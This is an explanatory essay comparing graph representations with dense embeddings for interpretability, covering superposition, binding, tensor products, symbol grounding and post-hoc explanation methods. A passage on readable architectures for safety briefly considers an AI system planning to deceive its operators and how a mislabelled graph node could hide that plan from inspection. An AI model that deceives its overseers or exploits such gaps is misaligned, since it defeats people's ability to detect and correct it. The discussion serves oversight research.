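# Are part-whole and relational graphs more interpretable than dense embeddings?

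## What are dense embeddings and part-whole graphs, and what counts as interpretable?

A neural network converts its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers called vectors, and does all its further work on them. In most networks these vectors are dense embeddings, meaning that most of their numbers are non-zero and information about any one thing is spread across many of them. Training sets the numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any individual one. An older tradition in artificial intelligence stores the same sort of content in a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, where a person has decided in advance what every node and edge means. Some researchers want to build this older kind of representation into modern networks so that people can read what the networks have learned.

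AI researchers moved from graphs to dense embeddings because embeddings performed better, and legibility had little to do with the change. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes early programs that answered simple questions from semantic networks, which were hand-made webs of concepts and relations. These programs generalised predictably, but they broke when the data were noisy or inconsistent, and connecting them to raw images or sound would have taken a prohibitive amount of human labour. Neural networks learn their representations directly from such data.

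### One car, represented twice

Take a photograph of a parked car. The car has a door, the door has a handle, and the front wheel is next to the door. A made-up dense embedding of the car might look like this, although a real one would have hundreds or thousands of numbers:

(0.41, −1.20, 0.07, 0.88, −0.35, 0.62)

A graph of the same car has four nodes and four edges:

- handle → part-of → door
- door → part-of → car
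- wheel → part-of → car
- wheel → next-to → door

Anyone who knows English can read the graph. A reader can also infer that the handle is part of the car, which is not on the list, because two part-of edges lead from the handle to the car. The reader can see that the graph omits the car's paint colour and make. The vector may well encode both, but a person cannot tell by looking at its six numbers. Given a second vector, the person could compute the distance between the two and judge whether the inputs were similar. To find out whether the vector encodes a door, they would need another tool, such as a small classifier trained to detect doors from vectors.

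Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you apply a random linear transformation to a word embedding and its inverse to the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, even though every coordinate now holds something different. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 0.88 in fourth place, to mean anything by itself. The exception is a layer that treats each number separately, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. That gives the individual coordinates, or neurons, a special status, and some of them correspond to a recognisable property such as a curve or a dog's snout.

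Each edge in the car graph is typed, meaning it is labeled with the name of a relation. The standard format for such graphs in computer vision is the scene graph. *Neural Motifs* (2017) defines a scene graph as a set of boxes drawn on the image, a class label for each box, and a set of triplets, each with a start node, an end node and a relation label. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (2021), a node can be a person, a place, a thing or a part of something else, such as an arm.

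### How a vector stores features

Elhage and colleagues use an example from neuroscience to show that "distributed", the usual word for codes like the dense vector, covers two different ideas. The example has sixteen pictures, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A localist code has one unit per meaning, so it needs sixteen units, including one for the red triangle. One kind of distributed code needs eight units, four for the shapes and four for the colours. Another kind gives each picture its own pattern of on and off, which takes only four units because 2⁴ = 16.

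People call both the eight-unit and the four-unit codes distributed, yet for a reader they are far apart. With eight units, "red" is still there to see. With four, the state of any one unit means nothing until one knows the other three. (The eight-unit code has a weakness too. When an apple and a pear appear together, one red and one green, nothing in it binds each colour to its fruit.)

Trained networks seem to do something else again. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents and uses, often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors and not to a single unit. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as a weighted sum:

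x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. We can recover a feature's strength by taking the inner product of x with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The answer is exact if the directions are at right angles to one another.

A vector with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles, and a network may have use for many more features than that. Superposition is the way round this limit: the features get directions that overlap. The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Let the features be "handle", "antlers" and "trumpet", and put their directions 120° apart:

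- handle: (1, 0)
- antlers: (−0.5, 0.87)
- trumpet: (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5. A picture with only a handle, at strength 1, gives the vector (1, 0). Its readings, or inner products with the three directions, are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative readings to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this works at every strength as long as only one feature is active at a time. With a handle and antlers together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after setting negatives to zero are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These identify the right features, but at half strength. With all three features, the directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0). An empty picture gives the same vector, so no method can distinguish the two pictures from their vectors.

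Storing more features than dimensions therefore depends on features being rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

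That was a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of it would carry over to real networks. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds direct evidence of superposition in language models in the results of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These features outnumber the model's dimensions, so their directions must overlap. This argument holds if the directions belong to the model and are not products of the method that found them. Overlap may also reflect meaning. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that the directions for related meanings lean towards each other. A dense vector can therefore hold relations as angles between directions.

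A unit can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, each represented by one unit, and rotate the pair by 45°. Both units then respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original code without loss.

### Three contrasts that get run together

The car graph differs from the car vector in form, density and naming. It consists of nodes and edges, only a few of the possible nodes and edges are present, and those present have names. These properties don't always occur together, as other representations of the same car show.

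| A representation of the car | Form | Density | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.41, −1.20, 0.07, …) | vector | dense | no |
| door 0.9, handle 0.7, wheel 0.8, metal 0.9 | vector | dense | yes |
| 10,000 entries, all zero except numbers 212, 4,071 and 9,380 | vector | sparse | no |
| nodes n1, n2, n3 with links r1, r2 | graph | sparse | no |
| nodes "door" and "car", each holding a long list of numbers | graph | dense inside the nodes | yes |
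| handle part-of door, door part-of car | graph | sparse | yes |

The top and bottom rows differ in three ways, so if people understand the bottom row better, the names alone may explain why. The fairest comparison for a named graph is a list of named scores, as in the second row. The graph adds edges, which record that the handle is on the door, while the list records only that there is a door and a handle. The case for graphs depends on how much those edges help a reader. A graph with nodes labeled n1 to n3 is about as opaque as a vector until somebody works out what the nodes are.

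### Kinds of relation

The conclusions a reader can draw from an edge depend on the relation it represents. An is-a edge links a kind to a broader kind. A hatchback is a car, so whatever is true of all cars is true of hatchbacks. A part-of edge doesn't transfer properties in this way, since a heavy car can have a light handle. Part-of edges do form chains, so if the handle is part of the door and the door is part of the car, the handle is part of the car. Next-to edges work in both directions but don't form chains. The front wheel is next to the door and the door is next to the rear wheel, but the two wheels aren't next to each other. If a graph leaves its edges unlabelled or uses one label for all these relations, readers can easily draw false conclusions.

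General facts and facts about one scene also tend to be stored in different graphs. A knowledge graph stores lasting facts as triples of head, relation and tail. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) gives the example that Klara works at BMW. *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) stresses that the relations in a scene graph depend on the image they appear in. Spatial relations are the clearest example. *Generating Multi-Sentence Lingual Descriptions of Indoor Scenes* (2015) used eight between pairs of objects, including next-to, behind and to-left-of. A part-of relation can express a general fact, such as that cars have doors, or a fact about one scene, such as that this door has this handle.

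Part-whole relations are common in such data. In the labelled images that *Neural Motifs* analysed, parts such as arms, tails and wheels made up about a quarter of all labelled entities, and 40.9% of the relations were "possessive", a group that includes "has", "part of" and "wearing". That percentage overstates how much part-whole structure the labels hold, because a coat, for example, is not a part of the person wearing it.

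### Where the structure sits

Systems can produce the same drawing of a car graph but otherwise have little in common. In one kind, the graph is the input. The network converts each node into a dense vector at the first step, and after that the graph no longer helps a reader understand the computation. In a second kind, the graph is part of the computation, and the system computes its answer by operating on the nodes and edges. In a third, a separate method draws the graph after training to explain a network that computes its answers without it.

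*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether the designers built the explanation in or added it afterwards, and graphs appear in both groups. Some researchers have extracted hierarchies of object parts from already trained image networks. Others have built classifiers that use a scene graph as an intermediate step. Here, "explicit graph representation" means only a graph that the computation uses.

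### Four tests of interpretability

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word for several distinct ideas, often without defining it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and still sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and step through its calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human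 in understandable terms, and focus on how to measure it.

Four tests follow from these accounts. Algorithmic transparency is not among them, because it concerns how training behaves and not what a representation means.

A representation is readable if it is small and plain enough for a person to follow, which is simulatability applied to representations. The car graph is readable with four nodes but would not be with five thousand. Lipton makes the same point about models often called interpretable by nature, arguing that a very long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

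Label accuracy means that a node, edge or concept represents what its label describes. Decomposability is similar, but it requires only that each part have an intuitive explanation, which can be false. For example, a node labeled "handle" might respond to any shiny horizontal strip. Greff and colleagues note that a symbol's connection to the world is entirely a matter of human interpretation, so a node's label does not prove what the node represents.

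A representation is faithful if the model computes with what the person reads. Suppose the car graph is correct in every detail, but the classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them. The graph is then readable and accurate, but it does not explain the classifier's decision. Lipton warns of this problem with verbal explanations: a second model trained to reproduce what human players said about their moves may give plausible reasons that do not describe how the model that chose the moves works. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a good verbal description of a feature inside a network does not establish that the network uses it. Establishing that requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the network's behaviour.

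Usefulness depends on what people can do with an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ideally test this on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A cheaper experiment gives lay people a simplified task. Given an explanation and an input, they predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct, or identify a change to the input that would alter the output. The cheapest evaluation uses a proxy, such as sparsity, instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. Like sparsity, the number of nodes in a graph is a proxy.

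A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Wan and colleagues compared six concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute their answer from them, on a standard set of bird photographs. As a proxy for understandability, they used the share of concepts active above a threshold, where lower is better. The original concept bottleneck model did best, at 21%. They then set the most influential concepts to zero and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. The score was 0.015 for the original model and 0.84 for a later variant, VLG-CBM, which had 43% of its concepts active. The low score does not prove that the original model ignores its concepts, since the remaining ones may carry the same information as those removed. But a person who read the short list and expected the answer to depend on the top concepts would have been wrong, even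 though the model was designed to compute its answer from the named concepts.

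## Why might built-in relations be easier to inspect?

In a graph, each relation is an edge between the two things it relates. A network that only adds feature directions together loses this information. This loss, which a few numbers are enough to reproduce, is an old argument for building relations in.

### Red square, blue circle

Suppose a network has four features and gives each a direction at right angles to the others:

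- red: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- square: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- circle: (0, 0, 0, 1)

A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). A picture containing both gets the sum, (1, 1, 1, 1). A picture with the colours swapped contains a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), which also sum to (1, 1, 1, 1). No probe can tell the two pictures apart, because they have the same vector.

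All four features can be read out at full strength, but the information about which colour belongs to which shape is missing. Overlapping directions don't cause this loss. Greff and colleagues use an older name for the problem, the "superposition catastrophe", which is confusing now that "superposition" usually means storing more features than dimensions. They trace a simple form of the problem to Rosenblatt's 1961 work on neural networks.

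A graph with the edges red → colour-of → square and blue → colour-of → circle distinguishes a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle, since swapping the colours changes both edges. But this only shows that a graph has an advantage over a network that only adds features. Wattenberg and Viégas survey other ways a network could represent relations in dense vectors, and sort most of them into three families: binding by matrices, by tensors, and by references across tokens. Each would complicate the search for readable features.

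### How vectors could hold relations

The simplest remedy is to apply a different matrix to each item before adding:

r = Ax + By

Let x be the colour of the square and y the colour of the circle. Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B swap its first two numbers with its last two. The red square and blue circle now give (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1). A blue square and red circle give (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). The two pictures have different vectors, and anyone who knows the scheme can read the square's colour from the first two places and the circle's from the last two.

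A designer can choose matrices that keep the slots separate, but training may not produce such matrices. The scheme still works with random matrices, but every number in r then depends on both colours. To read the square's colour, the reader has to know A and take the inner products of r with A·red and A·blue. Wattenberg and Viégas see a resemblance to the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind most language models. These layers use matrices of this general kind to copy information from one word's vector into another's.

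Anyone searching such vectors for features will find "red" twice. In the example, its direction is (1, 0, 0, 0) when the square is red and (0, 0, 1, 0) when the circle is. A sparse autoencoder would probably represent these as two unrelated features, so a catalogue that should have m entries would have 2m. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

Duplicates could also mislead people who try to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to the vector of the current one. "Toxic content" then has one direction, v, for the current word and another, Av, for the previous word. A probe trained only on vectors for harmless final words will learn Av, and may predict toxic output very well. But subtracting Av could have little effect if the network relies mostly on v. Several groups had already reported that the best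 direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. Echo features are one possible reason; another is that probes also pick up correlations that the network does not use. In either case, a feature can have an accurate label and still fail the test of faithfulness.

The second family multiplies vectors instead of adding them. If each of m features can combine with each of the others, there are up to m² combinations, and most occur too rarely for a sparse autoencoder to find. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may both be common enough to appear in the autoencoder's catalogue of features while "inspiring architecture" is not. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden content "dark matter". They point to a published catalogue of language-model features that has separate entries for prepositions in scientific contexts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for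 English prepositions in general. That pattern would be consistent with the model multiplying vectors, but it isn't proof.

In the third family, the relation lies between vectors. A language model keeps a separate vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. One token's vector might contain a pointer, meaning the position of another token, or two tokens might carry matching identifiers. In "the square is red and the circle is blue", "square" and "red" could share one identifier, and "circle" and "blue" another. Researchers have found signs of both mechanisms in transformers. Identifiers are hard to find with a feature search because their values may be effectively random, like the key of a database record, and only the match carries information. Someone who knew about the scheme could read the binding by comparing two tokens, but a search for recurring, meaningful directions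 might find nothing.

Distances between tokens can carry relations too. In BERT, an older language model, a single matrix M makes the following hold approximately for any two words in a sentence:

‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ number of steps between the words in the parse tree

A trained network with no built-in tree still had dense vectors arranged in the shape of a tree, which a reader could recover with the right matrix.

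Wattenberg and Viégas describe their worries about feature searches as conjectural, and they worked them out for idealised cases. *PolySAE* (2026) takes up the same worries with the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary sparse autoencoder must either give the word its own feature or represent it as "star" plus "coffee", which is also how it would represent a text that happened to mention both. *PolySAE* adds terms for interactions between features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) addresses a further difficulty. Later layers can make two features reinforce or suppress each other, so even if the features add up within the vector, their effects on the output may not. The paper tests this by keeping or removing subsets of features and measuring whether the joint effect matches the sum of the separate ones.

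### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the more ambitious argument that thought itself needs parts and relations. They were arguing against the connectionists, who were modelling the mind with neural networks. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. By contrast, someone learning a language from a phrase book could memorise one sentence and have no idea how to say the other. Systematicity is easy to explain if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, but mysterious if each thought is a single unit without parts. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

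This argument is about minds, not legibility, but it also bears on how easily a person can read a representation. Twenty names and five verbs make 1,900 sentences in which one person does something to another. A reader who knows the 25 parts and the rule for combining them can read all 1,900. If every sentence had its own unlabelled code, the reader would have to learn 1,900 codes.

A list of features that mention roles would not give a network the same benefit, because the list doesn't record which roles belong to the same relation. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. This works for "John loves Mary", but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}, which fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. The red square and blue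 circle example has the same ambiguity, but with objects instead of clauses. A feature such as "John-as-lover-of-Mary" would remove the ambiguity, but then the network would need nearly as many features as the language has sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the structure affect the system's behavior. In what they call a classical system, a rule such as "from P and Q, infer P" applies to any expression of the right form, and the form of the expression causes the result. A system that contains structured expressions but runs without using them is not classical. This requirement is close to faithfulness, and it rules out a graph that has no influence on the answer.

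### Smolensky's reply

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) developed a way for networks to represent symbolic structures. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of fillers in roles. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. Every filler and every role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid called the outer product. Adding the grids for all the bindings gives the representation of the sentence.

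Take these made-up vectors:

- John: (1, 2)
- girl: (3, 1)
- lover: (1, 1)
- loved: (1, −1)

John as lover gives a grid with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the girl as loved gives a grid with the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the grids for "John loves the girl" gives the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), or the vector (4, −2, 3, 1) when written out. The same procedure gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for "the girl loves John", so the two sentences have different vectors although they use the same parts.

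Multiplying the grid by the lover vector recovers the lover. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing by the squared length of the lover vector, which is 2, gives (1, 2), John's vector. Multiplying by the loved vector instead gives (6, 2), and dividing by 2 gives (3, 1), the girl's vector. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Smolensky shows that it can be exact even when they aren't, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others and each role has only one filler.

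The vector (4, −2, 3, 1) is a dense embedding by any standard. All of its numbers are non-zero, each depends on both people, and nobody could guess the sentence by looking at it. Yet it contains the whole structure. With different vectors, the same method produces something a child could read. Let John be (1, 0), the girl (0, 1), the lover (1, 0) and the loved (0, 1). The grid for "John loves the girl" is then:

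| | lover | loved |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| girl | 0 | 1 |

This is practically a graph with typed edges, and fixed matrices convert it into the dense version and back without loss. In an earlier and shorter account, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky writes that a unit in the grid is readily interpretable if the corresponding filler unit and role unit are.

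The tensor product of two vectors of 1,000 numbers is a grid of a million, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size again. Representing a handle in a door in a car would take a product of three vectors. Researchers have devised many ways to compress the grid back to the size of the original vectors, but recovery is then only approximate. It is also unclear whether trained networks use anything like tensor products. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and some positive signs in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

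Philosophers then argued about whether Smolensky had answered the challenge. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by running a symbolic system offers no alternative to symbols. Smolensky did not accept that his networks would be running a symbolic system, because he wanted them to process the whole structure in parallel instead of stepping through symbolic rules. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionists had been using structured representations all along, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the many candidate models available by then met the challenge.

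Dense vectors can also hold parts, roles and relations, so the case for graphs has to be that people can read graphs more easily. The designer of a built-in graph tells the reader the roles and the rule of combination. Someone inspecting a trained network must first discover which scheme it uses, if it uses only one, and then find the matrices or role vectors.

Some methods try to label relations after a model has been trained. *AlignSAE* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small language model with vectors of 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 10,000 or 100,000 unnamed features, plus one named slot for each relation the researchers want to track, and training rewards it when the correct slot dominates. A reader can use these slots to see which relation a question is about, but a single number per relation cannot also identify the two things that the relation connects.

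### Separate objects with dense insides

Greff and colleagues want to keep the advantages of both kinds of representation. They split binding into three problems: dividing raw input into things (segregation), keeping the information about each thing separate (representation), and relating the things to one another (composition). They argue that ordinary networks struggle because a new combination of objects may require information to flow along a new route, but the routes are largely determined by the architecture and weights, which are fixed once training ends.

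They propose "object representations", which are self-contained like symbols, so a system can rearrange them without blending them together. Each is still a distributed vector internally, so similar objects have similar codes. Someone inspecting such a system could see that a scene contains two objects, and perhaps how they are related, but would still need a probe to find out what either object was like.

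Greff and colleagues aimed for better generalisation, not legibility. They hold that a network need only *behave* like a system that manipulates symbols, with no explicit symbols inside, so a network could meet their goal completely and still be as hard to read as any other. Part of their evidence is also dated, because it relied on the failures of 2020 networks with unfamiliar combinations, and dense models have become far more capable since then. Their observation about labels has held up better: a feature that looks like an object detector may actually detect a texture that usually accompanies the object.

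### The safety case for readable architectures

People who work on AI safety also hope that reading what a system believes would let them find and correct a dangerous mistake before the system acts on it. Quasilinguistic neural representations are one design with this aim. They are graphs in which every node carries an embedding, so that the embeddings serve as words and the graph as grammar. AI systems are expected to keep much of their knowledge in large shared stores of such graphs, outside the networks that use it. An engineer could then correct an error roughly as one edits a list of statements, and the correction would reach every system that consults the store.

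Defenders of this design concede that it has major limits. The graphs would get their meaning from training rather than from a designer. Embeddings can express more than words, so translating them into English would lose something. In the worst case the defenders consider plausible, a reader could tell that an entry was about stars rather than molecules, but not which claim about stars it represented. Opaque networks would also still do the skilled work, such as driving or holding a conversation.

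Sceptics doubt that designers can remove the complexity that makes systems hard to inspect. If a system is forced to store its knowledge in simple graphs and still performs as well, the intricate processing that an unconstrained system relied on is probably still happening in the parts the designer left alone. Training reinforces any useful information, readable or not, wherever there is room for it. Defenders reply that this objection assumes a single all-purpose agent. In a collection of specialised services, each would have only the resources its task requires, leaving less room for unreadable processing. That would help, but neither side has measured how much room would remain.

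Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, is among those exploring inherently interpretable architectures, which are designed so that people can follow how they work. In the version closest to the graphs discussed here, a graph is the basic structure of the computation. Separate modules have separate functions, and people read the graph directly instead of using a second model to translate it. If the system planned to deceive its operators, the plan would have to appear in the graph. The proposal also calls for researchers to start with a small system they definitely understand, predict what it will learn and how fast, test the prediction, and enlarge the system only when the predictions succeed. This is a stricter standard than most interpretability work uses, because an explanation has to predict correctly, not just sound right.

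Supporters also admit that these design features are aspirations and may prove impractical. Some conversion into a human-readable format may be unavoidable, because the underlying computations are likely to be mathematical. A system that had to think in human language might lack the flexibility or precision to perform well. The argument about deception is also incomplete, because people can recognize a plan to deceive in a graph only if they know what the nodes represent. If a node is mislabeled, the plan can look harmless even when the whole graph is visible.

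### What remains when the names go

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made the classic complaint about labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which programmers were giving to parts of their programs. In the passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he objected that programmers who use such names assume what they ought to prove. He recommended calling the main loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

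He had the same objection to semantic networks, the ancestors of today's knowledge graphs. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, recounts his example of an is-a edge from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node contains nothing but its name. If you rename STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the edge looks far less impressive, though the computer does exactly what it did before.

Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly pointed out that the labels in a neural network diagram have no effect on how the network runs, so labeling a node "A and B" doesn't give the node any internal structure. An arrow between two nodes means only that one sends activation to the other. Symbolic systems do depend on the form of their symbols, but the symbols don't have to be English words, so replacing a word with the same code everywhere changes only what people see.

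McDermott's point suggests a test for any graph that people find easy to read. Here is the graph of the parked car with codes in place of names:

- G12 → R1 → G31
- G31 → R1 → G7
- G44 → R1 → G7
- G44 → R2 → G31

A reader can still count four things and two kinds of relation. Three of the edges are R1, and two of those form a chain from G12 to G7. If the system also has a rule that R1 is transitive, the reader can work out that G12 stands in relation R1 to G7 and check whether the system derives the same result. But the reader can't tell that the graph describes a car. It could equally describe an office in which a clerk works under a manager, the manager and a secretary both work under a director, and the secretary sits next to the manager.

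A reader learns what a graph is about almost entirely from the names in it. The structure lets the reader trace a conclusion back to the edges that produced it, delete one of them, and see what changes. A dense vector has no comparable units to start from until someone has found its features. Graphs keep this advantage even without names, as long as the system actually computes with the edges.

To justify restoring the names, we need evidence about what each node responds to. This connects McDermott's complaint to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains this as the problem of how the symbols in a machine could have meaning in themselves, independently of the people who interpret them. Harnad compared it to having only a Chinese dictionary, in which each definition consists of more symbols.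 He also compared it to a merry-go-round, according to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015). Adding more edges to the coded graph would not help, because they would only lead to more codes. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives his conclusion that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the world outside the system. Otherwise their meaning is parasitic on ours, like that of the words in a book.

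*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* considers the problem ill-posed, because Harnad started from a symbol system that somebody had already designed and then asked how to attach it to the world. Several authors have extended the problem to representations other than symbols, so dense vectors aren't exempt merely because they are dense. But interpretability requires less than Harnad demanded. A person inspecting the car graph only needs to know that G12 becomes active when there is a handle in the picture and stays inactive when there isn't. An experiment can establish this without settling whether the machine understands handles.

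*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's own solution as a hybrid in which sensory representations learn to sort inputs into categories, these categories ground a basic set of symbols, and all other symbols are combinations of the basic ones. Systems that attach a neural network to a graph work in much the same way. The network decides from the photograph whether the "handle" node should be active, and the rest of the reasoning uses the graph. We can inspect the graph's edges, but the decision that gives "handle" its meaning happens inside a dense network. Correct rules in the graph don't guarantee that this decision is correct, because a system can satisfy its rules with symbols that have the wrong meaning, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

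## What can post-hoc explanation recover from a dense model?

Even a system with a readable graph usually has a dense network underneath, so its users need to find out what that network has learned. Methods that do this after training are called post-hoc explanation. If they worked well enough, there would be little reason to build graphs into a network. The early methods, which produced heat maps and importance scores, have serious flaws. Newer ones recover graphs of features from ordinary trained models and are the strongest alternative to built-in structure.

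### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand directly. Rudin used "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the black box, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

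An imitation can also reach the same answers by a different calculation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions. Their model depended on race, and they alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's model may have matched COMPAS's predictions without matching its calculation, which would be a failure of faithfulness.

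Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate, contrary to common belief. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as well. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped her team correct problems in the data. The columns of these datasets already had meanings, such as a person's age, but pixels and the numbers in a word embedding don't, so somebody has to find meaningful features before writing rules about them.

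Her argument about imitation is incomplete, because a perfect explanation could still be worth having if it described the same computation in more readable units, just as programmers prefer source code to the machine code that does the same thing. But the explanation would have to match the model's calculation as well as its answers.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

For image classifiers, the usual explanation was a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the answer. Rudin reproduced two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same. Even a correct map shows only which parts of the image the network uses, not how it uses them.

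*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. One test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it fit them with more than 95% accuracy, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a medical scan's map stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

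The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed, as did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input, had mixed results. After several blocks of layers had become random, the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

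Later work weakened the case against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the randomisation test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the test as a standard check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where randomising the weights of a new image classifier changed its maps a good deal. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

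### What an importance score leaves open

Feature attribution scores each input feature of a model by its contribution to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many practical questions, these scores can be no better than guesses. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, which are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

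A made-up example shows the problem. A model approves loans from income alone. The applicant earns 50 thousand a year, and the baseline is one person who earns 20 thousand. Here are three possible models, with the probability of approval at four incomes:

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
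| Model C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a single input, completeness requires the score to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for all three models. Yet a raise of 10 thousand would make no difference under model A, help the applicant under model B and hurt them under model C. The applicant wants to know the effect of a small change in income, but the score compares them with someone whose income is very different.

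The general theorem is that any test based only on such scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

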